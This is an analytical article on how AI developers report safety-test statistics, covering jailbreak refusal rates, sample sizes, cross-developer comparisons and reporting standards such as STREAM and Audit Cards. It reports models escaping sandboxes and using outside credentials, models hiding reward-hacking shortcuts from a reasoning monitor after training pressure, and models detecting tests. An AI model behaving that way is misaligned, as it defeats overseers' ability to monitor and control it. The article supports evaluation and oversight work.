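The gain from 96.23% to 99.79% is only a few percentage points, but it cuts failures by a factor of 18. For an agent that meets 100 such attacks, the chance of failing at least once drops from almost certain to about one in five. An agent that reads thousands of hostile pages would still probably fail at least once.

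Real attempts are rarely independent, and a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) shows how far off the formula can be. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so extra attempts helped much less than the formula predicts. This test measures capability, but the same statistics apply to failures. When prompts vary in difficulty, the formula gives an upper limit on the success rate of repeated identical tries. An attacker who learns from each refusal may exceed that limit.

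The variation between prompts also affects what a developer should do about a failure rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives one average for jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick the model, in this case into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra's average could mean that each jailbreak works 8.5% of the time, so ten tries with any of them would succeed at least once with a probability of about 59%. It could also mean that 8.5% of the jailbreaks work every time and the rest never do. Repeating a randomly chosen one would then be pointless, but anyone who found one that worked could reuse it and share it. OpenAI could fix the second problem by finding and blocking particular prompts, but that wouldn't help much with the first.

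In another part of the Astra card, OpenAI reports repeated attempts properly. Automated attackers hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. When an attacker has n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the results as a curve, so readers can see how quickly the defence weakens as the attacker keeps trying.

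For some tests, developers report the hours spent testing instead of the number of attempts. Help Net Security reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works for a broad range of forbidden requests. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing how many attempts the testers made. A person might make ten serious attempts in an hour, while an automated attacker might make thousands. A method that worked for only one kind of request wouldn't count as universal, so the testers could still have found many narrower jailbreaks.

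### Small samples

The 3 ÷ n rule for a grader's errors also applies to a model's failures, so a model with no failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate close to 1%. A developer would need around 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000.

The number of prompts can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 prompts. But if the model reacts the same way to every wording of a scenario, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

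Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the Astra card that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Small samples can also make real deterioration look like chance. In a test that combines text with images, Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content, but OpenAI notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Readers need to know the size of the test to interpret that result. If a model's failures rose from 4 to 10 in a test of 200 prompts, or from 2% to 5%, the change would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The same percentage increase in a test of 2,000 prompts, from 40 failures to 100, would be clearly significant.

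Giving the counts solves much of this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report of an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), in which 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Readers can tell from "13 of 16" that the result is rough, whereas "81%" would look precise. The plausible range is about 57% to 93%.

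### When the test changes

OpenAI created its safety evaluations hub partly to let readers follow safety scores over time. The hub appeared while critics were accusing OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models without timely safety reports, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* has four groups of tests, which cover disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (factual errors) and the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The hub puts several models' scores on one page, so readers don't have to piece together numbers from separate system cards. But it covers only OpenAI's models, so readers can't use it to compare OpenAI with its competitors. OpenAI also describes the tests as only one part of how it decides about safety and deployment, so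 a good score isn't necessarily why a model was released.

A test eventually stops being useful because every new model scores close to 100%. OpenAI gives this reason for introducing the harder benchmark in the Astra card and for dropping two older prompt injection tests. The reason is good, but each replacement ends a series of scores that readers could use to follow progress over the years. The score reported for an earlier model can also change between cards, because OpenAI reruns earlier models in their latest versions.

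A benchmark built from cases that existing models handle badly, like OpenAI's, can also favour the newest model. Suppose two models each answer badly in 2% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak test. The prompts came from programs instructed to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. A second attack program, which OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, generated half the prompts. Those prompts show whether Astra learned more than the attacks it trained on, but they don't remove the disadvantage to older models.

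If OpenAI selected the cyber prompts in the same way, some of the cyber figure's rise from 59% to 91.5% may therefore come from that selection. But Astra also improved in the long-conversation tests, where the attackers differed a good deal from those in its training, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Safety tables from three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report safety results too differently for anyone to rank their figures together. The table compares OpenAI's jailbreak test, Anthropic's test of whether models break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the general safety score in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*.

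| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Google, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Attacks that the model refused | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Change in an automated safety score since Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Averaged over | A fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity | More than 1,800 scenarios | Prompts that test Google's safety policies |
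| Margin of error | 95% intervals | None in Help Net Security's account | None next to the score |
| Shown separately | Long conversations, in another test | No breakdown in Help Net Security's account | Multilingual safety |

OpenAI's is the most informative of the three, because its intervals let readers judge whether two models really differ. But OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention languages. If the prompts are mostly in English, a high score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in the other languages people use with ChatGPT.

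According to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Mythos 5.2's improvement over the earlier Mythos models is far too large to be due to chance. But its lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to only three or four scenarios out of 1,800, and the margin of error on each figure is about 0.8 percentage points, so the two models are statistically tied.

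The average also mixes scenarios where the model could solve the task only by escaping, which were the majority, with scenarios where it had a legitimate way to finish. Escapes in the second group would arguably be more worrying because they would be unnecessary. Anthropic also found that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real work.

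Google's text safety score in the Gemini 3 Flash card is "-3.1%", which Google defines as an absolute change, so it means 3.1 percentage points. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red. Without the colours, a reader has to infer from the surrounding text that the minus sign means fewer violations. Without a starting rate, the reader also can't tell whether violations fell from 4% to 0.9%, which would eliminate most of them, or from 40% to 36.9%, which would leave a serious problem.

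Google has kept the format in later cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* compares that model only with 3.6 Flash and concludes that the two perform similarly. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* makes the comparison with 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* makes it with 3 Flash. A reader looking for the safety policies that apply to 3.7 Flash has to go back through all of these cards to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. According to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Google made four Flash upgrades between December 2025 and September 2026. If safety had fallen by half a percentage point with each upgrade and Google had called every result "similar", the total loss would have been two points, but no single card would have shown it.

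To its credit, Google states in its Flash cards that the results come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. It also reports multilingual safety in a separate row, but that row is another average. If 19 languages scored 99.5% and one scored 80%, the row would show 98.5%.

Relative scores also let a developer choose the comparison. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi accuses Google of switching between two earlier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that its newest model always wins, most clearly in the sycophancy test. A comparison can be missing for innocent reasons, such as a test that didn't exist when the older model came out. Showing both older models in every row would reveal whether the switching favored the newest one.

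### Anthropic's compute figures

Anthropic's figures on its use of computing power, published on September 17, 2026, show how quickly a denominator can get lost. Soni, reporting for Reuters, put safety work's share of Anthropic's AI research compute at about 6% in one sample week in July, and at 12% within the research that AI did itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) used the same numbers differently.

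| Account | What the 6% means | What the 12% means |
|---|---|---|
| Soni | Safety work's share of AI research compute | Safety work's share of the compute for research that AI carried out |
| Ghaffary | Low end of the share of computing resources that went to "safety monitoring" | High end of the same share |
| EconoTimes | Safety work's share of AI research compute | AI-driven research's share of AI research compute |

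Soni's version, in which the 12% is a share of compute spent on safety, is probably right. Soni reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. That choice would lower a safety share but would not affect the share of research driven by AI. Ghaffary also treats both numbers as safety shares that depend on the type of research.

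The mistakes lead to different conclusions. A reader of EconoTimes would think that AI-run research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. Soni's reading doesn't give that share, but it does set a rough limit. If 12% of the AI-run research went to safety, and safety took only 6% overall, AI-run research can't have used much more than half of the total.

Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" suggests that Anthropic uses up to 12% of its computing power to monitor its models, but safety work can also include research on making models behave well. Ghaffary also describes the figure as a share of Anthropic's "computing resources" in general, whereas the original figure was a share of the computing power used for AI research. If research used half of the company's computing power, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total.

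Anthropic's 6% figure for safety's share of compute covers a single week, July 13 to 20, and one large training run that week could have lowered it considerably. The rule for counting work that advances both safety and capability could matter just as much. If a tenth of the compute had gone to work that advanced both equally, Anthropic could have counted all of it as safety work and reported 16% instead of 6%.

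### Google's hidden shortcuts

A developer can also measure something that is easier to see than the behaviour it cares about. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

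Someone who saw only the first number would think the penalty had worked. How well it worked depends on the denominator of the second pair of numbers. Suppose the denominator is all shortcuts, and the model did the same number of tasks before and after the penalty. For every 100 shortcuts it took before, the model discussed roughly 89 and did not mention 11. Afterwards it discussed roughly 35, which was 63.6% of the new total, so it took roughly 54 shortcuts and did not mention 20 of them. Total shortcuts would then have fallen by almost half, but hidden ones, which are harder to catch, would have nearly doubled.

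The result is worse if the shares are of all tasks, because hidden shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 364 per 1,000 tasks. The total would have fallen only if the model had initially discussed shortcuts openly in more than about 413 of every 1,000 tasks.

Hidden shortcuts increased on both readings, which supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The increase is also a reason to be cautious when a monitor that reads a model's reasoning finds less misbehaviour than before, as with OpenAI's 53% drop in flags for Astra.

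### "Rare", "low" and "minimal"

Developers often describe a risk in words instead of numbers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model presents "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control" and that its safeguards "curtail a majority of the risk". A majority could mean 51% or 99%, which would leave 49% or 1% of the risk.

Google DeepMind (2026) used a similar phrase after analysing a million tasks carried out by coding agents, reporting that the majority of the events its system flagged did not come from adversarial intent. They often happened because an agent had misunderstood its task or been overeager. This helps explain the causes, but a reader who wants to know how many flagged events might have involved adversarial intent needs both the number of flags and the size of the majority.

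In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked one in 47,000 decisions, which would count as very rare on that scale, yet this came to at least 21,000 blocks in a month. AI developers have no shared scale, and readers can't tell from a word like "rare" how many events to expect when a system makes a billion decisions.

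"Low" is even harder to interpret, because it can refer to how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or both. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was "low" on an automated assessment and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 later escaped the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Both results can be true, since the tests were different and most of the sandbox scenarios left the model no other way to succeed. But few people who read "low" in June would have expected a figure like 39% on any test of misbehaviour.

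Changes in a developer's own grades are more informative than the grades themselves. Anthropic wrote in its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had earlier assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. In August it raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", and it gave the 5.2 models the same grade in November. Readers can tell that Anthropic had become more worried by August, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold. They also can't compare a "low" from xAI with a "low" from Anthropic.

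"Minimal" has the same problem, and it also implies that nothing more could reasonably be done, a claim that needs separate evidence.

Developers can have a good reason to describe risks in words instead of numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers the most severe risks, calls estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical or empirical data. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a figure like "0.3%" would suggest knowledge that doesn't exist. Google still considers rough estimates useful because they help it decide which scenarios to study first.

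Even when the final risk is uncertain, developers should specify what evidence would change the grade. thezvi generally accepts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its next threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. If a developer decides this after seeing the results, it can always find that a new model is only a little more capable than the last one. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was cautious but had the same weakness. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't learn from that where the bar is.

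### Summaries and full tables

Developers can fairly reply that most readers need a summary. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and Google published 217 pages on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon alongside a 14-page model card. Even thezvi, who reads these documents for a living, skips parts of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra lists the main findings briefly and refers readers to the full card for the rest.

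This is a good reason to write a summary, but not to leave out the table behind it. A journalist with an hour needs the summary, while a researcher who doubts one of its claims needs the table. A summary can also include the most important thing that an average hides, by giving the lowest category score next to the overall one. In the opening example, the summary would add "lowest category: 80%" to the score of 99.3%.

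The statistical objection to full tables is stronger. If a developer splits 2,000 prompts evenly across ten categories and four languages, it has 40 groups of 50 prompts. A model with no failures in a group could still have a true failure rate of about 6% there. If the developer tests every group for a change at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%, assuming the groups are independent and nothing has changed. Journalists would write about the false alarm. The developer can reduce the problem by publishing the number of prompts and failures in each group and combining groups that are too small to give a reliable rate.

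Developers also worry that if they publish their test prompts, other companies could train on them and future models might recognise them. This is a reason to withhold the prompts, but not the scores by category, which don't reveal them. The scores could still guide attackers. Someone who learned that a model fails 20% of the time on chemical weapons in a particular language would know where to start. But an attacker with an automated tool could find the same weakness by trying each language in turn, so withholding the score only delays them. For the most dangerous subjects, that delay may be useful while the developer fixes the fault. It is much harder to justify withholding the score for fraud, or for self-harm, where the people most at risk from a weak category are ordinary users.

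## Published standards for reporting safety tests

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several standards for what developers should report alongside each test score. STREAM, the most detailed about graders, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. EvalCards, Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards apply to many more kinds of test but require less detail about how each answer was scored.

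### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about a test. The authors, who include staff of METR, GovAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, started from a checklist one of them had written to analyse earlier reports. The three lead authors each expanded it, merged their drafts and then collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a late draft to score two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

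| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation (efforts to bring out a model's full abilities) | 3 | Which safeguards were switched on |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
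| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

No ordinary test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three grading criteria apply only if people grade the answers, and three others only if a model does. Neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Three baseline criteria apply if the developer compares the tested model with people, and two others if it doesn't. An open-ended test with one kind of grader therefore has to meet 22 or 23 criteria.

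For each criterion, a report gets half a point for reaching the minimum and a whole point for meeting the full requirement. For example, the minimum for statistical uncertainty is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The total doesn't show which criteria a report met. A report that reached only the minimum on all six applicable criteria for construction and grading would get three points, the same as a report that fully described the questions, the scoring and the rubric but left out the graders.

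Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself. If a benchmark's creators published a human baseline and the developer doesn't repeat it, the developer gets no credit for it. Google's chain of Flash model cards shows why this rule is useful.

STREAM also addresses an omission that thezvi noted in the Mythos 5.2 card, which didn't state what biology score would have put the model over Anthropic's next threshold. For full credit, a developer must give the score ranges that would indicate the presence or absence of a capability, and state whether it chose them before running the test. It must also state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand in public or with a credible third party. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that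 a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, and calls for more testing.

### What STREAM requires about graders

For any test, the developer has to explain how it produced the answer key or rubric. To get full credit, it must also describe any quality checks, such as having a second group of experts review the answers. The remaining requirements depend on who or what applied the rubric.

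| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: who they were | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| Human graders: process | The instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human graders: agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a reason why none is suitable |
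| Automated grader: model | The base model | Any fine-tuning or other modification |
| Automated grader: process | The rubric and instructions, and how the grader judged answers | An example prompt, and whether the grader scored answers more than once |
| Automated grader: validation | Whether the developer compared it with human experts, another automated grader or neither | An agreement statistic and how much of the test it covers, or a reason for not validating |

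Even the minimum would show whether a person or a program did the grading. In the Astra card's section on difficult prompts, OpenAI refers only to "graders", so readers can't tell which half of the table applies. A single adjective is enough to fix this, as in the phrase "lightweight model-graded evaluation", which thezvi quotes from Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6*. That evaluation covered 1,000 transcripts and checked whether the model was refusing or deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities.

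The human-grading criteria also help readers calculate how much excluded answers could change a score. In the accompanying invented example, three microbiologists grade each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They discuss any disagreement and exclude the answer if they can't resolve it, which happens with 7% of answers. If the remaining 93% averaged 50%, the score with every answer included would lie between 46.5% and 53.5%, depending on how the excluded answers were graded. If the developer didn't mention the exclusions, readers wouldn't know that the reported score could be off by up to 3.5 points in either direction.

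The criterion on validating automated graders is weaker. In its example, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. A rank correlation measures whether two sets of grades put the answers in roughly the same order, not whether one grader is consistently harsher. If an automated grader gave every answer ten points less than the experts did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a model that deserved 65% would score 55%. With the 60% threshold from the earlier example, the developer would wrongly take that score as strong evidence that the model lacked the capability.

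Agreement statistics also don't give readers the recall and specificity they need to correct a score with the 1978 formula. A developer can get full credit by validating its grader against another program, or by briefly explaining why it didn't validate the grader. This fits STREAM's purpose, which is to assess reporting rather than the tests themselves. A high mark for grading therefore shows that the developer was open about its grader, but doesn't show whether the grader was any good.

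### A biology exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card

The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams working on bacteriophages used the model and submitted reports for grading. The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for studies of how much a model helps people, but they expect many of the criteria to carry over. STREAM's grading criteria fit this exercise well, and the table applies them to the passages that thezvi quotes from the card. The full card may include some of the details missing from those passages.

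| Criterion | In the quoted passages | Absent from those passages |
|---|---|---|
| Format and scoring | Submitted reports, a composite score, and a feasibility score out of 10 | What the composite score combines |
| Who the graders were | "Graders" | Qualifications, employer, number and recruitment |
| Process | Graders estimated how long the work would take without the model | Instructions, blinding, graders per report, and how they settled disagreements |
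| Agreement | Nothing | Any measure of agreement |

The results are harder to interpret without the missing items. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. If they knew which model each team had used, they may have expected the newer one to save more time. If two graders typically gave estimates as far apart as 10 and 20 days for the same report, the increase could also be due to chance unless many graders took part. The finding that no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility is reassuring only if the graders were qualified to recognise a feasible plan.

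A developer could fill the whole right-hand column in about five sentences, none of which would help anyone misuse a virus.

### EvalCards, Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary, called an EvalCard, of all the tests of one model. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and grouped the problems into reproducibility (whether others can repeat a test), accessibility (whether people can find and understand the results) and accountability (whether anyone can challenge them). An EvalCard lists the languages and kinds of input tested, then each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. It has separate sections for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders.

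A separate safety section makes gaps obvious. The example card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has scores on eleven capability benchmarks and "N.A." throughout the safety section. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, has a single safety score of 80.6 but lists the metric as "N.A.", so the table doesn't show what the score measures. Dhar and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce a human evaluation without clear criteria and evaluator instructions, but their example cards have no field for who or what graded the answers.

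Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, take a different approach, despite the similar name. Developers have rarely kept up with forms they must fill in by hand, so the researchers built a system that assembles records from existing databases and leaderboards. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each score has a path that shows exactly what it refers to. For example, the path for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH shows that the score is for a version called MATH-500, and identifies the subset and metric. When a language model did the grading, the view for researchers also shows how the evaluator configured that model.

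The system flags results that lack the settings needed to repeat them, and 96.5% of results lack at least one. The settings most often missing are the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers also looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. These figures describe what reached the databases, so a setting that a developer disclosed only in a long PDF might count as missing, although a reader comparing models is unlikely to search hundreds of PDFs for it.

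The paper's rate of disagreement between scores depends heavily on which results are counted. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one party, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations reported on the same metric. The second figure is more relevant to whether two companies' scores are comparable, but the threshold does not account for chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two more correct answers are enough to exceed it.

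*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an evaluation report cover the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The report should also justify its methods and state its assumptions and limitations. METR disclosed several of these details in its review of Anthropic's risk report, including Anthropic's right to veto publication.

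The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on selection, pay and conflicts of interest (0.15). None listed conditions that would make its results out of date, such as substantial further training. Scores also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. Several companies have since published much longer reports, so the scores are better evidence of what developers tend to leave out than of how much they disclose today.

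A complete Audit Card could still leave readers unable to judge a score. It would identify the evaluation team, but it might not give the error rate of an automated grader the team used, because Staufer and colleagues leave the technical details of each method to other standards.

### Using the standards for monitoring

All four standards deal mainly with tests, but parts of two of them could also cover the monitoring of real activity.

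| | What it records | Who or what graded | Use for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | One chemical or biological benchmark in detail | Six criteria | The criteria for graders could carry over |
| EvalCards | One model's scores on many benchmarks | No field in the example cards | Tests only |
| Evaluation Cards | Public benchmark results for thousands of models | Configuration of an automated grader | Tests only |
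| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | The evaluation team | Could describe an outside audit of a monitoring system |

In Anthropic's self-assessment system, Claude flags its own conversations. The base model and the outline of the process are already public. Under STREAM's criteria, the published 78% agreement with another automated reviewer would earn at least the minimum credit for validation, and probably close to full credit, even though that figure doesn't count the harmful conversations that both programs miss.

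A report on a monitor also needs fields that a report on a test doesn't, such as how much activity the monitor checked, what happened to the flagged cases and how long handling them took. GovAI's recommendations on internal monitoring include most of these fields, and a developer could combine them with STREAM's criteria for graders on a single page.

### Anthropic's recommendations

Developers have begun to publish their own advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) covers tests of how a model tends to behave, whereas STREAM covers what a model can do. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

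According to Ryan, Anthropic wants developers to prioritise three steps: defining what they want to measure before testing, validating automated graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. It also recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results. Reuel and colleagues found developers' own reporting poor in this area.

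In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari explains why to validate graders. Anthropic warns that language models used as judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own company. They may also pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Zhou and colleagues produced similar errors by adding refusals to harmful text. Anthropic recommends involving specialists, such as psychologists and biologists, who can decide what counts as a good answer. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, even though it would fail people who need help.

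Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, with one model playing the user and adapting to the replies. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This is closer to real misuse than a single question, but the chance of failure grows with the number of turns, as it does with repeated attempts. Grader errors also accumulate, so a grader that judged each reply separately, with a false positive rate of 1%, would wrongly fail about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations. Developers using this method should therefore publish the number of turns along with the score.

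Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme, advises applicants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail and to measure both harmful answers and excessive refusals.

The advice is sound, and its emphasis on validation and uncertainty addresses two of the worst problems with published scores. But a company can follow all of it without publishing enough for a reader to confirm that it did. The recommendations would be more useful to outsiders if developers reported on each one in a fixed format like STREAM's, with the number of human labels and the grader's error rates next to the score.

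Governments are also working on common guidance. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes has refocused on the science of evaluation and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It issued its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in July 2026.

### What companies disclose in practice

The largest Western developers now publish far more than they used to, but often leave out details that others would need to hold them accountable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. These frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI,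 which may have influenced its description of the frameworks as having "weak teeth", but readers can check for themselves whether a framework contains a threshold.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also discusses thresholds. It argues that the models' results often seem strong, and that the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate that a model is safe. More detail about graders wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer could report a perfectly graded score of 70% without explaining why 70% is acceptable. STREAM therefore has separate criteria for interpreting results.

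Many other developers publish no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 model releases by Chinese developers and found a published safety result for 3.6% of them, or about 31, so the rest have no reporting to assess. Some of the releases may be minor variants of models with published results, and some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

### Cost, hazardous detail and form-filling

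McCaslin and colleagues drafted example disclosures and found that many criteria take only a few sentences to answer, and they supply a three-page template. The work being disclosed can be expensive. In their example of validating an automated grader, three experts each regrade 192 responses. At eight minutes per response and $200 an hour, figures from elsewhere in their examples, this would take about 77 hours of expert time and cost roughly $15,000. A large AI company can easily afford that for each important test, but a university group or small evaluator may not be able to. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting could also take time away from the evaluation itself.

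Automatic collection, as in Evaluation Cards, reduces paperwork but can't recover an agreement rate that nobody measured. Validating a grader once and reusing the result for similar tests is a more promising way to save money, provided the developer repeats the validation when the grader or the model's style of answering changes.

A sample question and answer from a biological test could amount to hazardous instructions, so STREAM allows developers to black out sensitive parts of an example as long as the difficulty of the question remains clear. They can also give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include its statement in the report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so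 it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions.

This objection hardly applies to the items on graders. The number of experts, their qualifications, whether they graded blind and how often they agreed reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. The main exception is a rubric that contains the correct answers, but a developer can redact those too.

Developers may also fill in the forms without improving their tests, and this risk is harder to deal with. A badly designed test can meet every STREAM criterion if the developer describes it fully, and a report that nobody reviewed can get full marks for review on an Audit Card if the developer discloses this. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently checked the answer key. Specific questions are harder to answer with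 boilerplate, but a developer can still comply by answering "no".

Publishing a bad answer can pressure a developer to improve, because few companies would want to state in every system card that they have never checked their grader against a person. This pressure depends on someone reading the card. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that the reports mostly inform other evaluators. Journalists and competitors may be more effective at pressuring developers.

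A form also can't reveal a false statement or a missing test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A company willing to do that could also fill in a template dishonestly. Leaving out tests is easier, because it doesn't require a false statement. STREAM applies only to the evaluations in a report, so a developer could run five tests, describe the best two thoroughly and get a high mark. Registering planned tests in advance would make such selection visible, but developers have barely begun to do this publicly. When Reuel and colleagues checked the records for their 635 benchmarks, the field for a link to an advance registration was empty in every one.

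## What laws and agreements require developers to disclose

STREAM and the other published standards are voluntary, so developers can leave out the information they cover unless a law requires it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, already requires companies to count automated decisions separately and publish how accurate the automation is. The newer laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU require far less detail about who reviewed what.

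### The Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, requires companies that transmit or store users' content to report at least once a year on how they moderate it. Small companies are exempt. The report must describe any automated moderation and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means". The requirement has applied since February 17, 2024, according to a European Commission overview.

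Article 17 requires a company that removes a user's post or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must disclose whether the company used automation in making the decision and whether a program found the content. Online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, also send these statements, without personal details, to a public Transparency Database. If the user complains, Article 20 forbids the platform from deciding the complaint "solely on the basis of automated means".

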